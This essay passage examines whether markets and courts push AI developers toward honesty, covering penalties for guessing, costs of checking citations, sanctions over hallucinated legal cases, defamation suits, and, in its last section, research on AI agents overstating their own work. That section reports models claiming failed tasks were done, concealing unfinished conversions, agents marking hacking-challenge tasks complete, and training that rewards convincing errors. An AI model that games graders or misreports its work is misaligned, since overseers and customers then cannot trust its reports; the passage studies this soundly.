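| 0 | Any | 60 | 58 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 50 | 56.25 |
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 51 |
| 3 | 75% | −60 | 37 |

Without a penalty, the bold model ranks higher, although it makes almost six times as many mistakes. Even a small penalty, with c above about 0.06, would put the careful model ahead.

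Customers have their own c. If a correct revenue figure saves the fund's analyst $10 worth of work and a wrong one costs her $90 to fix, her c is 9, and she would want an answer only when the system is at least 90% sure. A developer that trains for the usual tests behaves as if her c were 0. This matters for premise 4 because customers influence training partly through public test scores, so a business that picks the model with the highest score may be rewarding the kind of guessing it will later complain about.

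### Scoring that states the penalty

Kalai and colleagues have since added "open rubric" evaluations to their proposal for rescoring the main tests. In these evaluations, each question includes the penalty, if any, for a wrong answer. A good model should then answer more freely when the penalty is low and hold back when it is high.

Stating the penalty for errors in tests matters because customers need different levels of caution. A bad suggestion barely matters to someone brainstorming shop names, but a wrong answer can have serious consequences for a nurse asking about a dose. If the tests don't state the penalty, a model can only learn one average level of caution, which will be wrong for both.

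There is some evidence that training can move a model along this scale. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, in which the model also earns a reward for saying "I don't know". This has nearly the same effect as penalizing wrong answers. If a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns half a point and a wrong answer earns nothing, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, just as with a penalty of 1. Moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models. The paper suggests the method may also help in everyday conversation, but its results don't establish this because they come from a mathematics dataset where every question has a known answer.

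The method also depends on the model's confidence being accurate. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* reports that models systematically overestimate their chance of being correct. Suppose a model estimates its chance at 90% when it is really 70%, and a wrong answer loses 3 points. The model will answer, because 90% is above the 75% threshold, and lose 0.2 points on average.

A penalty applies only to errors the grader finds. Developers often use a second language model as the grader, and the same paper reports that such graders favour longer answers and often miss subtle factual errors. Stated penalties could therefore make models much more careful about birthdays and revenue figures without discouraging guesses about things no grader can check.

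### When checking a citation stops being worthwhile

Some errors are far easier to see than others, even within one answer. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) describe asking Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 what PGGB stands for. Its suggestions included "Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E)" and "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau". The first visibly does not fit the letters, but the second does, so a customer has to search for it to learn that no such body exists.

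Whether she bothers depends on what an error would cost her. Let K be the cost of checking one statement, V her loss if she relies on a false one, and p the share of such statements that are false. Checking pays when p × V is greater than K, so she stops once p falls below

$$p^{*} = \frac{K}{V}$$

Suppose the analyst's time is worth $60 an hour and a bad citation in her memo costs her $200. Checking whether the cited article exists takes a minute, or $1, so she keeps checking until fewer than 0.5% of citations are fake. Checking whether the article supports the claim takes half an hour, or $30, so she stops once fewer than 15% of citations are unsupported.

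Fake citations might become rare while citations of real articles that do not support the claim remain common. Market pressure can end before either kind of error disappears, because a customer who stops checking has almost no chance of detecting errors, and the developer then has almost no reason to reduce them further.

Links and similar features make checking faster. If a link to the relevant passage cuts the half hour to two minutes, K falls to $2 and the analyst keeps checking as long as the error rate is above 1%. A developer that adds such links also exposes more of its own mistakes, so the links are a more convincing sign of quality than an advertisement.

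The links help only if people follow them. Zuckerman reports that more than two-thirds of Google searches end without a click on any result. Many of those searches need no click, such as a search for tomorrow's weather, so the figure overstates how often people skip a check they should make. *New sources of inaccuracy* suggests that people may also skip checks because an authoritative tone encourages trust or shallow reading. In terms of the formula, a confident answer makes customers underestimate p, so they stop checking too early.

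Customers with more to lose check for longer, which is one reason to be less pessimistic. A bank that would lose $10,000 from a bad citation should keep spending $30 to check each one until fewer than 0.3% are unsupported. A lawyer can lose even more if a court sanctions them for citing an invented case. Another reason is that developers sell much the same model to everyone, so strict customers may protect careless ones. But this protection covers only the errors that strict customers look for, so a bank that checks financial figures does little for someone asking about medicines.

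The second reply is that independent testers can do the checking. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding. Models must cite a source in the text for each factual claim, and an automated judge repeatedly searches the web for evidence. The researchers find that models still make plausible but unsupported claims, and that the problem gets worse over a long conversation because early errors lead to later ones. A customer who carefully checks only the first answer may therefore be checking the most reliable part of the conversation.

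### Code that passes its tests

Software seems to offer the strongest support for premise 1. Broken code often fails in front of the customer, and she or the AI system can run tests that show whether it works, although some systems report tests they never ran. Running a test takes almost no effort, so K is tiny and checking is worthwhile even when errors are rare.

A test covers only the cases its writer thought of. Suppose a wholesaler asks an AI system for a program that takes 10% off orders of more than 100 units, and the program also discounts orders of exactly 100. The wholesaler tests it with orders of 50 and 200 units, and both prices are right. If one order in 500 is for exactly 100 units, running 50 past orders through the program has only about a 10% chance of revealing the fault. Reaching a 90% chance would take about 1,150 orders.

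A programmer who thinks to check the boundary can find the fault with a single test, so customers who miss it lack expertise, not computing time. Complaints won't reveal it either, because buyers who receive the extra discount have no reason to object.

Training can repeat the wholesaler's mistake. If the developer rewards the model whenever its code passes a set of tests, a program that is wrong only at 100 units gets the same reward as a correct one unless some test includes an order of that size. Customers' complaints about code that crashes give developers a good reason to write more tests. Those tests will catch many faults that customers never would, but will still miss some that neither customers nor developers thought to look for.

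## Which AI errors courts make costly

AI output in legal briefs gets closer scrutiny than most, because opposing lawyers look for mistakes and judges can punish lawyers for them. In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for decisions that would extend the deadline, and it made up several. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief without reading any of the cases in it. Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. When the judge ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions, he filed excerpts that ChatGPT had also written.

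In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023), Judge Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith and fined them and their firm $5,000. He wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the mistake soon after Avianca or the court questioned the cases they cited, so the fine was partly for their conduct after the error came to light.

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database collects decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on false AI-generated material, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. It listed 1,455 cases in May 2026 and grew by about five a day to reach 2,184 by 10 October. The October count comes from Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data and analysed a copy of the database.

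Of the 1,492 American cases, Vaquill AI counts 885 involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026. Many ended in a warning. Of the 587 entries, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 list a dollar amount, which may be a fine or an award of legal fees. The median amount is $3,000.

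These counts are a poor measure of how often AI tools make errors, because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers wrote with AI or how many errors went unchallenged. They do show that lawyers still file fake citations after three years of published penalties.

### Why an invented case is cheap to prove

Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors in such cases. Invented citations made up 53%, misdescriptions of real cases 26% and false quotations 20%. The analysis covers only errors that someone noticed and a court wrote about, so these percentages don't measure how often AI systems make each kind of error.

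A legal citation gives a decision's location, so checking whether the decision is there takes no interpretation. One of the fake decisions in *Mata* was cited as "925 F.3d 1339", meaning page 1339 of volume 925 in the third series of the Federal Reporter. That page belongs to a different case. The clerk of the court that had supposedly made the decision confirmed that no party with the name in the fake decision had appeared there since the court's electronic records began in 2010.

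To show that a lawyer has misdescribed a real case, someone has to read the decision and argue about what it means. This is sometimes easy, as when ChatGPT's text cited a decision for a point about the effect of bankruptcy, though the decision is about penalties for lawyers' misconduct. But a decision may support a lawyer's point only in part, or only in different circumstances, and then competent lawyers can disagree about whether the description is fair.

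The law allows for such disagreement. Castel quotes the rule that "merely incorrect legal statements are not sanctionable", and explains that the requirement to prove bad faith is meant to protect vigorous advocacy. He also cites two lawyers who misled courts about real decisions. One used ellipses to change a holding, and the other failed to mention that a higher court had vacated the only decision he relied on. The courts admonished both lawyers but did not sanction them.

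How often an error is penalized affects how much checking a lawyer has reason to do. Suppose her time is worth $300 an hour. Looking up whether a case exists takes a minute, or $5, and reading it to see whether it supports her point takes half an hour, or $150. If filing a fake case costs her $3,000, looking cases up is worthwhile as long as more than one in 600 is fake. If a misdescribed case brings the same penalty only one time in ten, it costs her $300 on average, so the penalty gives her a reason to read the cases only if more than half are misdescribed. Lawyers have other reasons to read them, such as wanting to win, but those reasons existed before AI.

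Courts sometimes look at more than whether a cited case exists. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon, lawyers deleted the fake cases from a filing but left in the statements of law that the cases had supposedly supported. According to Vaquill AI, the court called this a cover-up, and the sum listed for the case, $110,204.38, is the largest among the entries for American lawyers. A new court rule quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* requires filings to include verification that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Whether the rule covers a filing that misdescribes what a real case decided will depend on whether judges consider such a case accurately cited.

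Checking tools may also make misdescriptions easier to find. Charlotin has built one that detects false references. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, from January 2026, the court issued a warning without establishing whether the plaintiff's brief contained any invented material. Charlotin's entry on the case reports that his tool found at least two fabrications and several misrepresentations. He offers to demonstrate the tool to readers, so he has some stake in its results, but anyone can check them against the decisions it names.

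### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

Two companies called Flycatcher sued many sellers for trademark infringement and related wrongs. In June 2025 Steven Feldman, the lawyer for one seller, Affable Avenue, filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the case. Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, found that the brief cited at least thirteen cases that did not exist and eight real ones that did not contain the words Feldman had quoted. Although they were on the same side, MacMull told Feldman that unless he withdrew the brief, MacMull would be ethically required to report the errors. Feldman blamed his loss of access to legal databases and asked MacMull to check a new draft. MacMull refused and wrote to the judge.

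Judge Katherine Polk Failla ordered Feldman to explain himself. His reply attributed a quotation to the *Mata* decision that does not appear there. The court traced the words through a Google search to a law firm's article. In August, two weeks before a hearing on his conduct, Feldman filed a proposed reply brief that cited another nonexistent case, which MacMull also caught.

Feldman testified at the hearing that he had AI programs review the first brief in three rounds, but admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself. When Failla said that a quarter of his cases did not exist, he corrected her, saying it was "fourteen out of 60 cited cases."

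Failla entered default judgment against Affable in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* on 5 February 2026. Affable lost without any ruling on whether its defence was sound, and the court will set damages after it deals with the other defendants. Failla wrote that she did not object to lawyers using AI. She imposed the penalty because Feldman refused to verify his filings, repeated the error after clear warnings and failed to admit what he had done.

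In October, Failla awarded MacMull $38,877.59 of the $43,086.59 he had requested in fees and costs, to be paid by Feldman personally, according to The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). She took 10% off the fees, mainly because Feldman practises alone and has limited ability to pay.

Finding the fake citations took little work, but securing a penalty for them took much more. At MacMull's rate of $575 an hour, his claim covers up to 75 hours of work, including time on the fee application. Arguing over whether Feldman had misread fourteen real decisions would surely have taken longer and had a less certain result. The National Law Review suggests the award may give opposing lawyers a financial incentive to look for AI errors. If so, lawyers hoping to recover their fees will look first for the errors that are easiest to prove.

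### Who pays

Affable lost its case and its lawyer, Feldman, owes the fees, while the companies whose AI tools he used lost at most a customer. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026), Affable's remedy now would presumably be a malpractice suit against him.

Courts usually sanction the people who file documents, not the companies that sell them software, because court rules bind only the filers. The penalties can still affect AI companies, since a lawyer who has paid a fine has good reason to switch tools. But others who read the order often cannot tell which tool to avoid. Vaquill AI found that only 117 of the 587 entries for American lawyers in the database name one. About 57 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, 14 mention Claude, and roughly 30 to 40 name products made for lawyers. Social Science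 Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) notes that Grammarly, a writing assistant, also appears in the database.

ChatGPT's lead is weak evidence of its quality, since it may just have the most users. Paying for a specialist product doesn't remove the problem either. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that look up real documents before answering. The tools have probably changed since then, but lawyers who bought them for safety still had to check the results.

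Courts have also penalized errors unrelated to case law. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer in a murder appeal over police testimony that ChatGPT had invented, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. A court can check testimony against a record, just as it can check a citation.

### Suing over what an AI told a customer

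Customers can also sue a business whose AI misled them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. According to its answer, he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. But the answer linked to a page on the airline's website with the opposite rule, that passengers could not claim the reduction after travelling.

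Moffatt kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told him, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

Moffatt could compare the chatbot's written answer with the airline's official rule and calculate his loss from the fares. If the chatbot had instead steered him to a more expensive flight by describing the cheaper one without enthusiasm, he would have had no rule to check the answer against, and he probably would not have known he had lost anything. The tribunal also held the airline responsible, not whoever supplied the technology behind the chatbot. A business in that position has good reason to demand accurate answers from its supplier, at least about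 its own prices and rules.

### Suing over what an AI wrote about someone else

Defamation law protects people when published falsehoods damage their reputations. Those people may never have used the AI system that produced them, so competition for customers does little to protect them.

When a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit, it falsely stated that the complaint accused Mark Walters, an American radio host unconnected to the case, of fraud and embezzlement. Anyone who read the complaint could see the error. Walters sued OpenAI, but in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company without a trial.

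Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) explains that the judge first found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had repeatedly warned Riehl that it could be inaccurate, and he admitted that he had not believed the accusation, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) stresses. Mealey's *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025) gives a further ground. As a public figure, Walters had to show "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, but he could not.

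Walters could prove the accusation false, but he lost because he could not prove that Riehl believed it or that OpenAI was at fault. Riehl's caution helped OpenAI, since a falsehood does little harm to a person's reputation if the reader doesn't believe it. A reader who does believe it has no reason to check it or tell the person concerned. OpenAI's warnings also helped, although a warning on every answer does not show readers which answers are wrong. This was the decision of one state trial court, and judges elsewhere may give such warnings less weight.

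Other claimants have sued over similar statements:

| Case | The AI's false statement, according to the claimant | Evidence that could show it false | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Battle v. Microsoft* (2023) | A Bing search summary merged an aerospace educator with a man of nearly the same name who had a terrorism-related conviction | The two men's separate biographies | The court sent the dispute to private arbitration in 2024 |
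| *Starbuck v. Meta* (2025) | The activist Robby Starbuck took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 | His whereabouts that day | Meta settled in August 2025 |
| *Starbuck v. Google* (2025) | Starbuck faced accusations of sexual assault and other crimes, with news reports as sources | The absence of any such reports | No trial by the end of 2025 |
| *Wolf River Electric v. Google* (2025) | A search summary stated that Minnesota's attorney general was suing the solar company | Public court records | No trial by the end of 2025 |

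Every statement in the table is about an event or a person's identity, so records can settle it. Wolf River also claims to have a kind of evidence that Walters lacked. It says customers cancelled contracts after seeing the search results and told the company about them. The subject of a falsehood is more likely to hear from someone who believed it when it appears in a search summary that many people see than when it appears in a private conversation.

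None of the four claims is about a summary that was accurate but unfair. Suppose an AI system had described Wolf River accurately but mentioned every complaint about the company and left out most of the praise. The company might have lost the same customers, but it would have had little to sue over.

### Opinions and forecasts

In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the Supreme Court explained that under American defamation law, a statement on a matter of public concern must be provably false before there can be liability, at least where a media company published it. The court refused to exempt everything phrased as an opinion, because an opinion can imply facts. For example, records can disprove "I think the attorney general is suing that installer," but they usually can't disprove "I would look for another installer."

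The law on company statements to investors has a more precise rule. A company selling shares can be liable for a false statement of fact in its offering document even if it did not intend to mislead anyone. Omnicare, which supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes, sold shares with an offering document stating that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued the company over payments from drug manufacturers, and investors claimed that the document had been false.

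In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion that turns out to be wrong is not a false statement of fact. But the words "we believe our contracts are lawful" do assert one fact, that the company believes this, so the statement would be false if the managers privately thought the contracts illegal.

The court also held that investors can win if a company leaves out facts that make even a sincere opinion misleading. A reasonable investor expects an opinion in such a document to have some basis, so a company could mislead by giving its view on the law without disclosing that it hadn't consulted a lawyer or that it knew the government disagreed. Investors have to point to particular facts that the company left out, rather than simply allege that it had no good basis, and the court acknowledged that this would be hard.

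The distinctions in *Omnicare* also apply to the analyst's investment memo, although the case does not govern what an AI system tells its user. The memo's recommendation to buy the freight company's shares may be wrong without being dishonest. Proving it insincere would require evidence about what the system internally represented as true. In a suit against managers, emails or witnesses might show what they believed. For a model, the nearest equivalent is Ren and colleagues' comparison of answers under pressure with answers to neutral questions. A court might, however, consider only what the company selling the system knew.

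The rule about an opinion's basis is more promising, because courts can sometimes check how someone reached a judgment even when they can't check the judgment itself. A recommendation to buy implies that the system read the documents it was given. If a log shows that it opened only three of the twelve filings, the analyst has a specific fact to complain about, even though nobody can prove the recommendation was wrong.

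The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives American companies a "safe harbor" when investors sue them over forward-looking statements such as profit projections. A company is generally protected if it labels the statement as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings about why results might differ. Even without the warnings, investors must prove that whoever made the forecast actually knew it was false or misleading. The safe harbor has exceptions, including a company's first sale of shares to the public.

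Congress wanted companies to publish forecasts without facing a lawsuit whenever one failed. That makes sense for a single forecast, because one failure proves little. But a company whose forecasts are always slightly too optimistic gets the same protection each time, unless investors can show that it knew a forecast was misleading when it published it. The safe harbor protects companies that issue shares and certain people acting for them, so it would not cover an AI developer whose system gave the analyst her 70% figure. She would still have to show that the figure was not just an honest estimate that failed.

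The safe harbor is stricter than the ruling in *Walters* in one respect. Courts generally expect the warnings to be specific to the company, so a standard sentence about uncertainty is not enough. If courts held AI developers to a similar standard, a general notice that the system makes mistakes would protect them less than a warning that it is often wrong about, say, accusations in legal documents. Developers would then have a reason to find out where their systems fail.

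### What liability adds to the market

Liability changes the earlier condition for when honesty pays. There, g was the seller's gain from a falsehood, d the chance that the customer detects it and L the profit lost if she leaves. Let D be the damages a court would award and s the chance that a customer who detects the falsehood can prove her case. Honesty then pays when

$$d\,(L + s\,D) > g$$

With the earlier invented figures, a recommendation that favours a sponsor gains the seller $2 and costs it ten cents on average, because only one customer in 500 finds out. If damages are $10,000 and that customer can always prove her case, the expected loss rises to $20.10, and the seller has a strong reason to be honest. If only one such customer in a hundred can prove her case, the expected loss is 30 cents, and favouring the sponsor is still profitable.

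Liability can therefore also pressure sellers to avoid errors that few people detect, as long as those few can prove them. It gives a remedy to those who were never customers, such as Wolf River. Damages can also depend on the victim's loss, which the earlier condition left out. All three effects help most when a record contradicts the AI's statement.

Lawsuits can sometimes uncover evidence that customers could not otherwise see. In American civil cases, each side can demand documents from the other, a process called discovery. A customer who sued over a biased recommendation might obtain the developer's sponsor contracts, training instructions and internal tests, which could prove a bias that no single answer reveals. If developers owed customers a stricter duty, such as the one a trustee owes, an undisclosed sponsor contract might itself be a legal wrong.

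But discovery comes after the complaint, and a judge can dismiss a complaint that does not allege enough facts. In lawsuits under the 1995 act, discovery usually starts only after the judge has ruled on whether the case can proceed. The analyst at the investment fund has one memo and a recommendation that sounds reasonable. She would need some evidence of the sponsor's influence before a court would order the developer to hand over the records that could prove it.

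## An AI's account of the work it has done

An AI system that works for hours hands over a result and a report on how it got there. Claims in the report, such as "I ran the tests" or "the analysis is complete", are a borderline case, because customers can check them, but checking takes longer as the task grows. A customer can see in seconds from a log of the system's actions whether it ran the tests. To find out whether the analysis is complete, she has to know everything the task required and check each part, which can take much of the time she hoped to save.

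Checking a sample takes less work than checking everything, but it reliably exposes only large omissions. Suppose a firm asks an AI system to summarise 200 contracts, and the system skips five and makes up plausible summaries for them. Someone who rereads ten contracts at random has a 23% chance of picking at least one of the five. To have a 90% chance, they would need to reread 74, which would take more than 18 hours at 15 minutes each. With five omissions among 1,000 contracts, they would need to reread about 370. If the system had skipped half the contracts, rereading ten would almost certainly have been enough.

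### One heavy user's experience

In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described how often AIs' reports on their own work had misled him. His account, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, is mostly about Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Anthropic models that newer ones have since replaced. He writes that they exaggerated what they had done, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. This happened mostly on large or difficult tasks that were outside ordinary programming and hard to grade automatically.

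In one case, Greenblatt asked a model to set up some new computers with an existing script. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the model reported that the task was done. He discovered the failure when he tried to use the machines.

In another case, which is harder to call a lie, a user asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running several operations at once. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they tested code that had not changed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. That description was true, but it hid the fact that the conversion had not happened.

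When Greenblatt asked the model whether it had actually done the conversion, it said it had not. He finds that models are mostly honest when he asks directly, so checking can take as little as one question, but the customer has to think to ask it. Another model showed him a tidy sample from a dataset it had built and mentioned no problems. It told him that the dataset's questions gave away part of their own answers only after he asked about problems.

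Asking routinely worked less well. Greenblatt's system did not let a model stop until it had promised in writing that it had finished the task and gone through a checklist. Models sometimes wrote this when it was false. An honest answer to an unexpected question is therefore weak evidence of what a model will write when it must give a particular answer before it can stop.

All this rests mainly on Greenblatt's own use of AI and impressions he gathered from others. He pushes models to the limit of what they can do and often leaves them running unsupervised. He expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary software to see much less of the problem. He also acknowledges that some of the failures may show a lack of ability instead of dishonesty. A reader who commented on the post reported similar behaviour in AI Village, a project in which AI agents carry out open-ended tasks, saying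 that agents there cheated at a hacking challenge by marking its tasks as completed.

### Nine models on scientists' requests

In August 2026, K-Dense, a company that sells an AI system for scientific work, released a wider measurement. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models identical tools and the same 178 opening requests, which real users had sent to the company's service, with any attached files. Three language models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8 Max and Grok 4.5, judged each of the 1,602 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 were also among the nine models tested.

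The judges did not see which model had done the work. They received the request, the final answer, the files the model produced, and a digest of every tool it used and every error it met. They could therefore compare a report with the record behind it, which few customers do. Each judge scored the run out of ten and could attach any of 16 failure tags. The most common tag, "overclaiming", appeared on 31.4% of the 4,806 assessments. It meant that the final answer "overstates quality, completeness, or certainty of what was done".

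| Model | Developer | Mean score | Assessments tagged for overclaiming | Assessments tagged for stopping early and declaring the task done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 8.04 | 6.4% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 7.61 | 32.6% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 7.46 | 9.7% | 7.7% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 7.17 | 31.8% | 5.2% |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 6.96 | 27.5% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google | 5.84 | 68.2% | 8.4% |
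| Muse Spark 1.2 | Meta | 4.27 | 34.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 3.86 | 44.2% | 40.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA | 2.78 | 27.3% | 21.5% |

Brueckner and colleagues conclude that overclaiming does not track overall capability. Their best example is the pair of models in the second and third rows, which have nearly equal scores but very different rates of overclaiming. Across all nine models, however, higher-scoring models tended to overclaim less (rank correlation −0.47). The correlation is −0.76 without Nemotron, which is unusual because 65% of its runs broke off before the end, often leaving no finished report in which it could overclaim. Some of the correlation arises because the same judges gave both the scores and the tags. Capability therefore seems to explain part of the difference in overclaiming, but models of similar quality can still differ widely.

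No human scored any of the runs, and the judges often disagreed. At least one judge tagged 54.4% of the runs for overclaiming, but all three tagged only 12.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored its own work higher than its general strictness would predict, and it scored Claude Opus 5 about 1.8 points lower than the other two judges did.

The published rates limit how much one biased judge could have affected the results. Each rate weights the three judges equally, so even if GPT-5.6 Sol never tagged itself, the other two tagged it in at most 9.6% of their assessments on average. Even if Sol tagged Gemini 3.6 Flash every time, the other two tagged it in at least 52% of theirs on average. So the gap between those two models is real as far as these judges can tell. The gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna is less certain, because Opus 5 received about 174 overclaiming tags in all and Sol assessed it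 178 times, so those tags could all have come from Sol.

K-Dense sells a system built around models like these, so it gains if they look weak on their own. Still, its results make it unlikely that Greenblatt's experience was limited to him or to one company's models. The results also fit other users' reports to him that overselling was less of a problem with Codex, OpenAI's coding system.

### How grading can reward an overstated report

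Greenblatt thinks the main cause is reinforcement learning on tasks that graders cannot check well. He suspects that this training rewarded models for skipping the parts where they might visibly fail and for not mentioning it.

Suppose a task has one hard part, which the model gets right 40% of the time if it tries. The grader gives one point for work that looks complete and nothing for a visible failure, and it detects a silent omission one time in five. Trying then scores 0.4 points on average and skipping scores 0.8. Trying scores higher only if the model would succeed more than 80% of the time, so the harder the part, the stronger the reason to leave it out. If the hard parts are also the ones a customer finds hardest to judge, she will miss more by checking a random sample of the work than the earlier arithmetic about contracts suggests.

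Greenblatt considers a simpler explanation for some of the early stopping. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, and Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it reached that limit, perhaps because training had taught it that running out of room was risky. This could explain why a model stops early, but not why its report leaves out the unfinished work. Developers also train models directly on the character they want them to have, but in his experience that has not been enough to remove the problem.

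*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that seemed to show the effect of grading as it happened. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the stage of training that uses human ratings. The researchers trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

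For the question task, the experiment used two reward models. One learned from people's ratings of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two models. For programs, the researchers first watched how people checked code. These people wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed its two easiest tests.

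They then hired people to judge the models' work before and after training, and paid them more when they were right. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

| Task and reward | Change in share of work judges approved | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong work that judges accepted, before → after |
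|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed, so the higher approval came from more convincing mistakes. Judges who checked programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain the higher approval. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test a judge wrote, much as the wholesaler's discount program passed with orders of 50 and 200 units. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

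The results on the question task have not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens, from an average of about 5,000. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the passage at all.

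They reran the version with the Chatbot Arena reward, using the full passages, a newer model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of staying near 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. Each run needed eight high-end processors for about three days. They did not repeat the other version of the question task, the programming experiment or the tests with human judges.

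*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, includes the original researchers' reply. They say cutting long texts is common outside the richest laboratories. They deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to read a long document before rating an answer about it.

That defence makes the experiment look more like a test of what training produces when the grader cannot check answers than a test of ordinary training by a careful developer. In that setting, the model learned to argue well for answers it mostly had no way of getting right. Once the grader and the model both had the passage, the same kind of reward made the model more accurate. This fits the argument that checking decides what a model learns, but unlike Greenblatt's experiment, this one did not involve a model that had the truth available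 and left it out.

The programming result is more reliable. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short there too, but Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept that optimising for human approval can reward a model for misleading people, and that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions.

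### Developers as their own customers

There is good reason to expect AI developers to fix overstated reports even if outside customers rarely catch them, because developers use their own models for research and such reports waste their own money. An ordinary seller does not bear its customers' losses, but a developer using its own model does. If models do $1 billion worth of a developer's research in a year and misleading reports waste 3% of it, the developer has $30 million a year to gain from better grading. It can also check the work more easily than other customers can, and it controls the training.

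Greenblatt gives this argument considerable weight. He expects companies will have to solve these problems to a significant extent before they can hand AI research over to AI, and he expects the versions that are easy to notice to improve fairly quickly. In April 2026 he gave about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it would be almost completely gone. Both forecasts are for tasks as hard for the models of 2027 as his were for the models he was using. He was less sure about exaggerated reports than about models stopping early for no good reason.

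How much this helps other customers depends on how the developers do it. Greenblatt lists four ways and asks how each would affect AI safety research, his example of work that is hard to check.

| What developers might do | Effect on work that is hard to check |
|---|---|
| Collect better training data for research tasks that are fairly easy to verify | Perhaps little |
| Steer their research towards results that are easy to measure, and train models to be extremely good at those | None |
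| Find better ways for people to supervise AI on tasks where human judges mostly agree | Helps with some of it |
| Find general methods that make good behaviour spread from the tasks in training to others | Mostly or fully solves the problem, unless models are deliberately deceiving their developers |

The first two routes could be profitable without changing the investment memo's account of how the recommendation was reached. The fourth would affect that account, but only if its effects carry over from one kind of task to another. Overall, Greenblatt thinks commercial incentives might help a great deal without solving the problem, because they do not push strongly towards good work on the most confusing questions.

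Developers can also protect themselves without protecting anyone else. Greenblatt reduced the problem in his own work with checklists, smaller tasks and AI reviewers, though the models' reports sometimes fooled the reviewers. By his estimate, such measures solved one part of the problem by about 80% and another by about 50%, but they had side effects, such as slower work. A company that builds similar checks for its own staff saves itself money, but outside customers get the same model as before unless the company changes its training.

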